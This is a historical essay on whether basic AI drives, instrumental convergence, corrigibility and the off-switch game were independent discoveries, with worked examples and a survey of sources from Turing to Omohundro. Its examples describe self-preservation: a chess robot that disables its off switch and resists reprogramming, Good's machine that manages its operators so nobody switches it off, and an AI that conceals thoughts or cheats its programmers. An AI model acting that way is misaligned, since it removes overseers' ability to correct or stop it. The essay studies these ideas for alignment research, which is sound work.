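# Basic AI drives, instrumental convergence, corrigibility and the off-switch game: independent discoveries or one lineage?

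## The four results and how to tell whether they were independent

Basic AI drives, instrumental convergence, corrigibility and the off-switch game are four ideas about how a capable artificial agent would act towards people who try to stop it or change its goals. They belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The four founding papers, one for each idea, appeared between 2007 and 2016. Their authors worked at a company in Palo Alto, a university centre in Oxford, and an institute and a university in Berkeley.

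At first glance, the four results look like multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same result without learning it from one another. But a lineage, in which each author took the idea from an earlier one through reading or personal contact, would leave much the same list of names and dates. The difference matters because authors who reach a result separately lend it some support, beyond the endorsement it gets from authors who repeat a predecessor. It also affects how much the result depended on any one person. A result that several people reached separately would probably have appeared before long without any one of them, while a result with a single source might have come years later.

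### The four works

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that these systems would try to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, California, posted the paper on 30 November 2007. Later authors cite it as Omohundro (2008) because it came out in February 2008 in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference, a meeting on artificial general intelligence.

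The instrumental convergence thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an article in *Minds and Machines* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom claimed that certain intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

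Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist correction. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set out conditions for an agent with a shutdown button and reported that they knew of no solution that met them all. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper first appeared on 18 October 2014 with MIRI's web announcement, *New paper* (2014), three months before the workshop in Austin, Texas, that included it in its proceedings. Nayebi (2026), in a machine ethics workshop paper, still defines corrigibility by paraphrasing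 the 2015 conditions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models shutdown as a two-player game between a robot and a human. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide. The paper shows that a robot that is unsure what the human wants, and treats the human's decision as evidence about it, has an incentive to leave the decision to the human, provided the human chooses well enough. All four authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Abbeel also listed affiliations with OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute.

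### Two claims in four papers

Omohundro and Bostrom predict that goal-directed agents will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. Soares et al. and Hadfield-Menell et al. ask whether people can design an agent that does not resist shutdown.

The two predictions use different words for much the same content. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains "drives" as instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that his treatment differs from Omohundro's in some substantial ways "although the underlying idea is the same".

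The four results are not four independent sources of support for the prediction, because "Corrigibility" and "The Off-Switch Game" both start from it and cite Omohundro for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do add something, since they considered the existing arguments informal and built their game partly to check them, but they knew beforehand which conclusion they were checking.

The papers agree less on design. Soares and colleagues considered making an agent uncertain about its own utility function, and judged that this would not be enough. They imagined an agent that is meant to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but does not yet know what produces it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, based their solution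 on uncertainty about the objective. The two design papers address the same question but give different answers, so they are not a multiple discovery.

### Goals, utility and a worked example

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values this for its own sake, but people with very different aims do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with most of those aims.

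A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent usually cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The size of the numbers means nothing by itself, because multiplying them all by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the agent's choices, as Soares and colleagues note.

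Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains the prediction with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is turned off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off. He had used the same robot in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins in a day. It wins 10 if left running, but there is a 0.4 probability that its operators will press the off switch in the morning, in which case it wins none. The robot can disable the switch beforehand, which takes as long as one game.

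| What the robot does | Operators press the switch (0.4) | Operators do not press it (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch working | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Disables the switch first | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot disables the switch, since 9 is more than 6. More generally, let V be the utility of a full day's running, p the probability that the operators press the switch, and c the utility lost by disabling it. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected utility of (1 − p)V and disabling it gives V − c, so the robot disables the switch whenever c is less than pV. Here pV is 4, so the robot would give up almost four games to stay on. Its utility function doesn't refer to survival, which matters only because the robot cannot win games without it.

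The same arithmetic applies to acquiring resources. If the robot had to give up one game to fetch a second computer but could then win three more, the total would be 10 − 1 + 3 = 12, and the robot would fetch it. The arithmetic also applies to changes of goal. Suppose the operators want to reprogram the robot to play draughts. Its present utility function assigns a day of draughts the value 0, the same as a day spent switched off, so the robot has the same reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even for an agent intelligent enough to realise that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

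Instrumental convergence is the observation that the robot's reason to resist shutdown hardly depends on its goal being chess. If its goal were instead to count grains of sand or calculate decimals of pi, two of Bostrom's examples, the condition that c is less than pV would be the same. If the cost of resistance is high or the probability of shutdown is low, that condition can fail, and the robot then leaves the switch alone. Omohundro also grants that the logic does not apply to "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. Both authors therefore write of tendencies or likelihoods.

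In these terms, the corrigibility problem is what number the designers should assign to a shutdown instead of 0, so that the robot has no reason to prevent or cause one. In the off-switch game, the robot starts out not knowing whether its plan is worth 10 or some negative number, but the human does.

### Multiple discovery and degrees of dependence

The sociologist Robert K. Merton spent years studying how often scientists discover the same thing. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently. These include what he called rediscoveries, in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery that someone else made years earlier.

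A discovery that only one person ever makes is a singleton. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, quotes Merton's 1961 hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that look like singletons. One of his cases is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

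Merton's explanation was that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He conceded that nobody knows how many people of what ability a given problem requires, because the historical record shows who succeeded but usually not how many tried and failed. A discovery may be far from inevitable when only a handful of people are working on it.

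Independence in this sense means ignorance of the other person's result. It does not mean isolation. Merton thought the solitary scientist as much a fiction as the Robinson Crusoe of old-fashioned economics, because researchers far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. For a small field, whose members read each other's drafts, a simple division into dependent and independent is too coarse. Four degrees of dependence are useful:

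- The author took the result from a predecessor. The new version may be clearer or more exact, but there has been one discovery.
- The author took the problem from a predecessor and found a new answer to it. The answer may be original even though the question has a single source.
- The author shared background theory and a social circle with the other discoverer, and nothing more specific than that.
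- The author had no traceable contact with the other discoverer or the other discoverer's work.

Under Merton's definition, a borrowed result is not an independent discovery, but two people who share only a background can still make the same discovery independently. He thought discoverers normally shared a background. A paper can also be related to different predecessors in different ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, cite Omohundro for the prediction that agents will resist shutdown, describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and his co-authors, and give their own solution.

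Shared background affects how much an agreement proves. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who worried all his life about priority, once consoled himself in a letter that "the voice which is heard by two at once appears to be more real". Merton, who quotes the letter, agreed that independent discoveries of the same thing help confirm it, but he added that people have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. One obvious way is for both to learn a false premise from the same teachers.

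The risk is real here because the four papers draw on one tradition about rational agents, with expected utility at its core. If two authors start from that theory and separately conclude that agents will resist shutdown, their agreement supports the claim that the conclusion follows from the theory, but it doesn't support the theory itself, which some critics rejected. Omohundro recalls people at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to shout that economics does not describe intelligence.

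### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence can help show whether the four results were independent: citations, acknowledgements, documented meetings, shared vocabulary and examples, and the method used to derive each result.

A citation shows that the author knew the earlier work by the date of publication, but not that the idea came from it, because authors sometimes discover earlier work after developing the idea themselves. Sigmund Freud worked out an interpretation of Michelangelo's Moses and then found an 1863 book that had anticipated much of it. According to Merton, Freud regretted finding the book, but he still discussed it in his essay.

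A missing citation shows even less. The surgeon William Halsted complained in a letter that he had taught Wölfler, a colleague in Vienna, to use cocaine as an anaesthetic. By Halsted's account, Wölfler had declared the drug useless in surgery, then published an enthusiastic newspaper article about it without mentioning Halsted. Someone who read only the article might conclude that the two men had never discussed the subject.

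Publication dates also need care. Bibliographies date Omohundro's paper to 2008 and *Corrigibility* to 2015, but both texts were public the year before. The authors must have had their ideas by then, and may have discussed them with friends long before.

Acknowledgements record some of that talk. Bostrom thanks nine people by name for comments and discussion, including Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored *Corrigibility* two years later. This shows that Armstrong knew the argument about convergent goals first-hand. It doesn't show what he contributed, because authors use much the same words to thank a reader who supplied a central idea and a reader who caught a small mistake.

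A documented meeting shows that one person could have told another about an idea, but unless someone kept notes, what they discussed is a guess. Public talks are better evidence. The transcript of Self-Aware Systems records what Omohundro's audience heard in 2008, including the statement that a chess robot will resist attempts to turn it off. The lack of any recorded meeting is weak evidence of independence among people who went to the same few conferences and wrote on the same websites.

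Shared vocabulary and examples can reveal influence that citations don't show. The more arbitrary the shared detail, the stronger the evidence, because two people are unlikely to come up with it separately. "Goal-content integrity" is therefore better evidence than "off switch", a phrase anyone might use. Soares and colleagues introduce "goal-content integrity" as one of Omohundro's terms, but it is a section heading in Bostrom. Omohundro's abstract describes systems that protect their utility functions from modification. Most likely, Soares and colleagues knew the idea in Bostrom's wording and credited it to Omohundro, who had published it first.

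Different vocabulary, however, is poor evidence of independence. Bostrom deliberately avoided the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a felt urge, the kind people sometimes resist through willpower. He remarked that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return.

How an author derived a result shows what they could have produced from their own training. Soares and colleagues approached shutdown by combining two utility functions and looking for values that leave the agent indifferent between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their reasoning to a theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. The human's decision is free information for their robot. Because this method is so different, it is good evidence that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the answer on their own. It isn't evidence of where they found the question,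 since a person who has already heard a conclusion can look for a new proof of it.

A shared method doesn't establish copying either. Bostrom stated the same theorem about information in a 2012 footnote to explain why agents would value knowledge, citing the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell later co-wrote the off-switch paper. The theorem appears in both works because both drew on common textbook theory, and neither had to take it from the other.

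An author's sincere statement that nobody gave him an idea is evidence of independence, especially when it goes against his own interest, but it isn't proof, because people can forget where their ideas came from. Merton describes cryptomnesia, in which a person takes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis published what he thought was a new way of numbering tables, then learned that a 1932 handbook had used it. The handbook was almost certainly in his office, and although he could not remember opening it, he could not rule out that he had. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for the experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses. When he later told the story to a congress, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea himself eighteen years before that night. Someone who can forget and rediscover his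 own idea can do the same with another person's.

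## Earlier statements of the ideas, to 2006

People feared that machines would escape human control long before Omohundro's paper of 2007. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and wanted people to destroy them all first. The instrumental convergence thesis is the narrower claim that machines with many different goals would share a reason to resist human control. Alan Turing and I. J. Good imagined machines taking control without explaining why they would want to. Marvin Minsky's best-known example includes a reason, but only for one goal. The general claim was in print by June 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that some subgoals serve many final goals and will therefore appear even if nobody designs them.

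### Off switches, 1951 to 1970

Turing mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio talk first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that the human species would still feel greatly humbled. In another lecture of about that date, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he predicted that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, quotes the passage in a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), written under his username, lukeprog. In that lecture, Turing's machines take over because they are cleverer than people. He does not say what goals they would have or that they would interfere with the switch, so he states neither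 the general claim nor an instance of it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that because a machine works much faster than people, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal from them about his position. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

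Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. This applies to any purpose, but it is a claim about badly chosen objectives, and the factory doesn't resist anyone. Wiener came closer to discussing resistance when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supported this by saying that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and gave no argument from the machine's goals.

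Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was warning about control and did not yet claim anything about what goals such a machine would have.

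Some people had suggested that operators should simply be ready to cut the machine's power. By 1970 Good had explained why this might fail, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. The machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots so that nobody switched it off. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He described resistance to shutdown in detail decades before anyone used the word corrigibility, but he assumed that the machine would want to stay in power without explaining why.

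In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program similarly comes to protect itself and acquire resources. This is only a single instance, though lukeprog lists the book under "convergent instrumental goals", a label that comes from Bostrom's 2012 article.

### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky's example includes the reason that Good left out. An AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture related to prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that will help. It does this because the proof is hard and requires computing power, not out of ambition or ill will. This is still one example, but it is close to the general claim because almost any other hard problem would work as well.

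The remark is hard to date because writers usually cite it second-hand. *Marvin Lee Minsky*, a biographical web page, paraphrases it as a warning about an AI with an "innocuous mathematical problem". The "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words.

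*The Mind of the Machine* quotes a 1966 passage in which Minsky left open whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. The passage does not mention a mathematical problem or a machine seizing resources. In 1984 he wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story "True Names", which lukeprog lists with other works on machines whose rules have unintended consequences. The earliest firm date for the Riemann example is June 2001. By then Yudkowsky was treating it as a variant of one of the objections he heard most often, and he discussed it without mentioning Minsky. Minsky's remark about the example is undated, but he may well have made it years earlier.

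### "Convergent Subgoals"

The Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, a text of some 280 pages, on 15 June 2001, after several drafts had circulated. In it, Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute the year before, used "Friendly AI" for advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He called a final goal a supergoal and an instrumental goal a subgoal.

He begins his discussion of convergence by doubting a claim he had often heard, that dangerous motives would simply "emerge" in a complex AI. He thought most people who said this were projecting human psychology onto machines, since evolution gave humans a taste for power and survival that an AI need not have. He wanted anyone who predicted an emergent failure to provide a concrete scenario, and he tried to provide one himself in the section "Convergent Subgoals".

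Yudkowsky wrote that certain subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals", and gave acquiring personal effectiveness as the most obvious case. He then argued that this is a special case of a broader subgoal, which is for the future to contain an effective agent with the same goals. A stranger with identical goals who had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would be just as good. On his account, an agent tries to survive because its own survival is a simple way to ensure that such an agent exists.

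Suppose the utility of the chess robot in the previous section counts games won by itself or by any identical robot, and an identical spare will play the day's ten games if the operators switch the first robot off. Shutdown then doesn't reduce the first robot's utility, so it has no reason to give up even one game to prevent it. The prediction that an agent will protect itself therefore depends on the agent being hard to replace.

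Yudkowsky also gave exceptions. The argument assumes a goal that needs "constant tending and supervision", or one that the agent can achieve more fully with such tending. An agent might instead have a goal that, once achieved, no later event can undo. After achieving it, the agent would have no further use for its own existence. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would then stop acting, go on pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". An agent whose supergoal is to terminate itself will not adopt the usual subgoal of survival, an exception Omohundro also made.

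The exception for once-off goals applies only after the agent has succeeded. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a once-off goal, since nobody can later make a correct proof incorrect. Until the agent finishes the proof, it has the ordinary reasons to stay switched on and to acquire computers.

Yudkowsky sorted the convergent subgoals into those designers could work with and those they should avoid. Most of the subgoals have a counterpart in the list Bostrom published eleven years later.

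| Bostrom's list (2012) | Nearest equivalent in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Yudkowsky's advice to designers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Survival, as a way to keep an effective agent with the same goals in existence | No separate entry |
| Keeping final goals intact | Preserving the current supergoal content | Avoid |
| Better reasoning | Self-enhancement and curiosity | Work with |
| Better technology | No separate entry, though he mentions "massive physical capabilities" | None |
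| More resources | Turning matter, including human bodies, into computing hardware | Avoid |

He also included functional equivalents of human aesthetic perception, which Bostrom did not.

Yudkowsky wrote that the gain from converting the whole solar system into computers "may be extremely minor", but that the AI would still prefer to do it if nothing in its goals counted against it. Suppose the extra hardware raises the chance of a correct proof from 0.9990 to 0.9991. An agent that cares only about the proof would convert the solar system for this gain, because it gives no weight to anything people would lose.

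Shortly before he listed the convergent subgoals, he wrote that they are "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He meant that convergence gives a subgoal no special power over the supergoal it serves, though the sentence read alone looks like a denial of the modern claim. An AI whose supergoals include the welfare of people won't dismantle them for hardware, because that would defeat the purpose of the hardware. He also guessed that mathematicians could prove that every specific goal system has some subgoals that are not convergent. But he still considered convergence the primary reason to make sure that the first superintelligent AI is Friendly, since the typical AI with other goals would convert the solar system. Bostrom and Omohundro would not have disagreed with either point.

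Yudkowsky disagreed with later authors mainly about how easily people could avoid the catastrophe. He thought an AI could cause it in two ways. First, a Friendly AI might fail to look far enough ahead while working on somebody's request for a proof. He proposed simple checks against this, such as counting the grams of matter that an action would affect, and argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm. He also expected many small mistakes in the laboratory before a large one. Second, the programmers might make the proof itself the AI's supergoal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". In both cases, he assumed that programmers who try to give an AI the right supergoals will more or less succeed.

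In these three pages he gave the general claim, a mechanism for it, two exceptions and most of the list. He did not apply the argument to an off switch, and he treated it as a side issue in a design document, whereas Bostrom made it one of an article's two theses.

### Goals as approximations

Yudkowsky worked hardest on one convergent subgoal, the preservation of an AI's current goals. In his example, an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers want to delete G3. If the AI stops them, its future self will pursue G1, G2 and G3, so all three of its present goals will be fulfilled. If it lets them go ahead, only two will be, so it stops them. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI whose supergoals are "correct by definition" has a motive to resist any change to them. But he added in a footnote that if someone threatens to destroy the AI unless it changes its goals, it may be rational to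 change them, and more rational still to cheat if the AI thinks it can get away with it.

He illustrated the problem with four invented conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. In the first, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that he meant something else, and the AI answers that revising its goals would make the copies less likely. In the second, the programmers have added a higher goal of satisfying the programmer, so the AI offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. In the third, the AI agrees to the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest. In the fourth, the AI reasons that it may have misunderstood and that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer first.

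Yudkowsky called the proposal behind the fourth conversation external reference semantics. The AI treats the content of its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, called Friendliness, and not as the definition of Friendliness. He compared this with two other designs. An AI that aims at whatever its internal concept labelled "Friendliness" contains could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, a failure he called wireheading. An AI that aims at the particular description stored there now has no reason to replace it, but is "too stable", because it will also defend the description against its own programmers. An AI that takes the description to be an approximation has no reason to replace it with something easier or to defend it against correction. Changing its beliefs about Friendliness does not change what is Friendly, just as changing its concept of the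 sky does not change the sky's colour, and a correction from someone who knows better is useful information.

Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show how much weight an AI could give a programmer's word. The AI thinks an action X is 90% likely to be Friendly. It also estimates what the programmer would say if X were Friendly and if it were not, and Yudkowsky expressed these estimates as numbers of possible worlds out of 100,000.

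| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, given the programmer's response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single objection from a programmer lowers the AI's confidence from 90% to almost zero. If the programmers say nothing, its confidence rises slightly, because they are more likely to speak up about unFriendly things.

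The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to ask the programmers questions. Suppose Friendliness might be X or Y, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing the right one if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't. These figures hold whichever is right, so the AI can see that asking is worthwhile without knowing the answer. Uncertainty about the goal makes no difference to most choices, because it applies equally to every option, but it counts against an action that would prevent the AI from learning more about Friendliness. The AI thus has a reason to keep the programmers able to correct it. Yudkowsky insisted that this reason should come from the uncertainty itself and not from a separate goal of letting programmers make changes, which he thought would fail like the goal of satisfying them.

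This is the main idea of the off-switch game, stated fifteen years earlier. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example and a verbal argument, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a formal model and proofs. Yudkowsky's programmer types comments at a keyboard, whereas the human in the off-switch game decides whether to switch the robot off.

Yudkowsky also anticipated an objection to the idea. He warned that merely attaching probabilities to an AI's supergoals would not make it safe, because the so-called supergoals would probably turn out to be proxies for whatever events or signals can adjust them. Calling a number a probability "doesn't make it one". If typed approval raises the number, the AI's real goal may become the approval. Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors made a closely related point in 2015 with an agent that has the goal of human satisfaction, as in the second of his conversations,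 and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. Yudkowsky seems to have been returning to his own earlier worry.

His scheme also requires the AI to trust that the programmers know more about Friendliness than it does. At first it believes this because they have told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really are reliable. If the AI has any independent reason to distrust them, however, their assurances can't remove its doubts, because untrustworthy programmers would give the same assurances.

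### Safeguards that the AI accepts

Yudkowsky held that safeguards on an AI that can rewrite itself work only with its consent, because it can remove any restriction it does not want. He thought an AI could consent even against what a human would call its own interests, if it considered itself in the third person. A young AI would recommend safeguards for another AI that was new and untested, so it should recommend them for itself, since the same facts apply.

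Let q be the chance that the AI will become unFriendly, H the harm that a safeguard would then prevent, and h the harm the safeguard would do if the AI stays Friendly. The AI should want the safeguard whenever qH is greater than (1 − q)h. If q is 10%, H is 100 and h is 1, then qH is 10 and (1 − q)h is 0.9, so the AI accepts the safeguard even though it will probably only get in its way.

His main example is the rule that the AI should never try to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. The programmers observe the AI, compare its idea of Friendliness with their better one, and correct the difference. Concealment would interrupt this process, so an AI that wants to be Friendly has a reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers might be wrong, in which case hiding from them would be the Friendly thing to do. But he argued that an AI that believes concealment is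 justified is more likely to have gone wrong than to be right, and that errors by the AI would be more disastrous. An AI that understands this in advance should want a safeguard that blocks all concealment by its future self, even when that self considers it justified, because a malfunctioning AI would also consider itself justified.

He described a simple version, the "poor man's flight recorder", which would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI could not alter. An intention to hide something would then appear in the record before the AI could act on it. He expected an AI that understood the purpose of the rule to apply it to other cases, for example by not disabling the interface programmers use to make changes. If somebody deleted the safeguards, the AI should rebuild them.

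The 2001 safeguards already contain much of corrigibility. The AI tolerates correction, helps with it, does not deceive its programmers and maintains the means by which they correct it. When Yudkowsky and his co-authors took up the subject in 2014, he was returning to a problem he had worked on thirteen years earlier. Their version was harder in that they wanted an agent that would cooperate even if its designers had given it the wrong utility function, whereas the 2001 safeguards rely on the AI being Friendly when it accepts them. Yudkowsky said that an AI that has departed from Friendliness probably won't care about the rule against concealment. The flight recorder partly addresses this, since it keeps working after the AI stops wanting it to.

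The deference in Yudkowsky's scheme is also temporary. A young AI should complain as much as possible about human decisions that look catastrophic to it, but still follow them, because young AIs are wrong more often than their programmers. An AI far more intelligent than humans could ignore the rule against concealment, and Yudkowsky could imagine circumstances in which he would want it to. He does not discuss shutdown in the sections on safeguards and on external reference semantics, and he does not raise the 2015 paper's central question of what utility an agent should assign to a press of the off switch.

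### Earlier texts and the contact with Bostrom

Yudkowsky had been writing about the goals of AI for several years by 2001, mostly on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists that began in 1991. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a half-finished text on how to build a self-improving AI. The text's section on goals led to an argument between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in February 1999.

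In 1999 Yudkowsky defended a view close to the opposite of the modern one. He had told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals, and that in a broad class of formal goal systems the reasoning would produce these goals "totally independent of what goals they start with". Bostrom replied "What?!?", and on 24 February Yudkowsky (1999) tried to explain in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*. His claim was that final goals would converge, rather than instrumental ones. Bostrom's 2012 article opens by stating the contrary orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal.

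Two days later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined that he and Nick Bostrom had each built an AI. Bostrom's would start with the goal of maximising joy, and Yudkowsky's with an Interim Goal System, a method for working out goals without being given any. In a follow-up, *Summary: Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that designers who think goals are arbitrary will "just graft them on", and that an arbitrary goal breaks down when disturbed. Another message in the debate, *Re: Posthuman mind control*, mentions self-preservation only as one of several things an AI might come to believe in, along with objective morality and whatever the programmers tell it.

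Yudkowsky gave up this position in stages. In March 1999 he wrote, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that he had separated the Interim Goal System from the idea of an objective morality. The AI would merely assume that one option in every choice is the "most correct". By about September 2000 he wrote, in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, that programmers could give an AI default goals after all, in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

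*Creating Friendly AI* seems to retain parts of the old system. An AI that does not know the correct goal but assumes that there is one resembles the later AI that treats its goals as an approximation. A search for conclusions that do not depend on the starting goals could also easily lead to subgoals that do not depend on them. The closest hint of the second idea before 2001 is in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, a mailing-list message apparently from September 2000. It refers to "self-enhancement or some other standard subgoal" of a Friendly AI, but this claim concerns only one supergoal. The general claim therefore dates from June 2001 at the latest. An earlier version may exist in the drafts of *Creating Friendly AI* or in the 1998 text.

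Bostrom's paperclip example appeared in his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The example combines goal preservation with resource acquisition. Bostrom called the goal completely arbitrary, but he did not yet say that many different goals lead to the same subgoals. The example is stronger than the Riemann hypothesis in one respect, because the machine can never finish making paperclips, so Yudkowsky's exception for once-off goals does not apply.

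By then Bostrom had known Yudkowsky's views on the goals of AI for at least four years, and *Creating Friendly AI* was available online. Bostrom also warns in his paper of a failure to give a superintelligence the "supergoal" of philanthropy, and "supergoal" was Yudkowsky's word. So he had probably read some of Yudkowsky's work, though the word may have been common on the mailing list. The shared word is weaker evidence that he took the argument from Yudkowsky. In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom balked at the idea that an AI's goals would not depend on the ones it started with. A machine that keeps making paperclips because someone gave it that goal fits his side of the argument better than Yudkowsky's.

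## Omohundro's basic AI drives, 2007–2008

Yudkowsky gave convergent subgoals three pages of a long design document in 2001. Six years later, Stephen Omohundro devoted two papers to much the same claim and supported it with a theorem from economics. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving AI systems will come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory, and that such agents will show four drives. *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted eight weeks later, makes the argument more directly and lists the drives differently.

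Omohundro came to the subject as a programmer. According to Edge's biographical page *Steve Omohundro*, he had been a professor of computer science at Illinois, designed two programming languages and written the 3D graphics system for the mathematics program Mathematica. He opened his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* of 24 October 2007 (Omohundro, 2007) with the Ariane 5 rocket, which blew up because of an overflow error in its software. He also recalled about 30 lines of code that fifteen researchers and students had examined for six months before anyone noticed a fault. He concluded that people should not write software. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on a system that would improve itself, and he wanted to know how it would behave after rewriting itself many times.

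### From self-improvement to expected utility

Omohundro's argument applies to any system that chooses actions because they make its goals more likely to be met. As he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

A capable system can change its own program. A better program improves every later action, so the gain accumulates. Suppose the chess robot, which wins ten games a day, gives up one day to rewrite its search program and then wins eleven a day. After ten more days it has made up the lost games, and it is ahead from then on. In a talk on 19 March 2008, which Omohundro (2009) posted alongside *Creating a Cooperative Future*, he said a better algorithm would matter much more to the robot than a way to sit closer to the board.

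Self-modification is also risky for the same reason. If the robot accidentally changed a circuit so that it came to like basketball, it would play less chess for the rest of its existence. So the robot has a reason to study its own workings in detail before it alters them.

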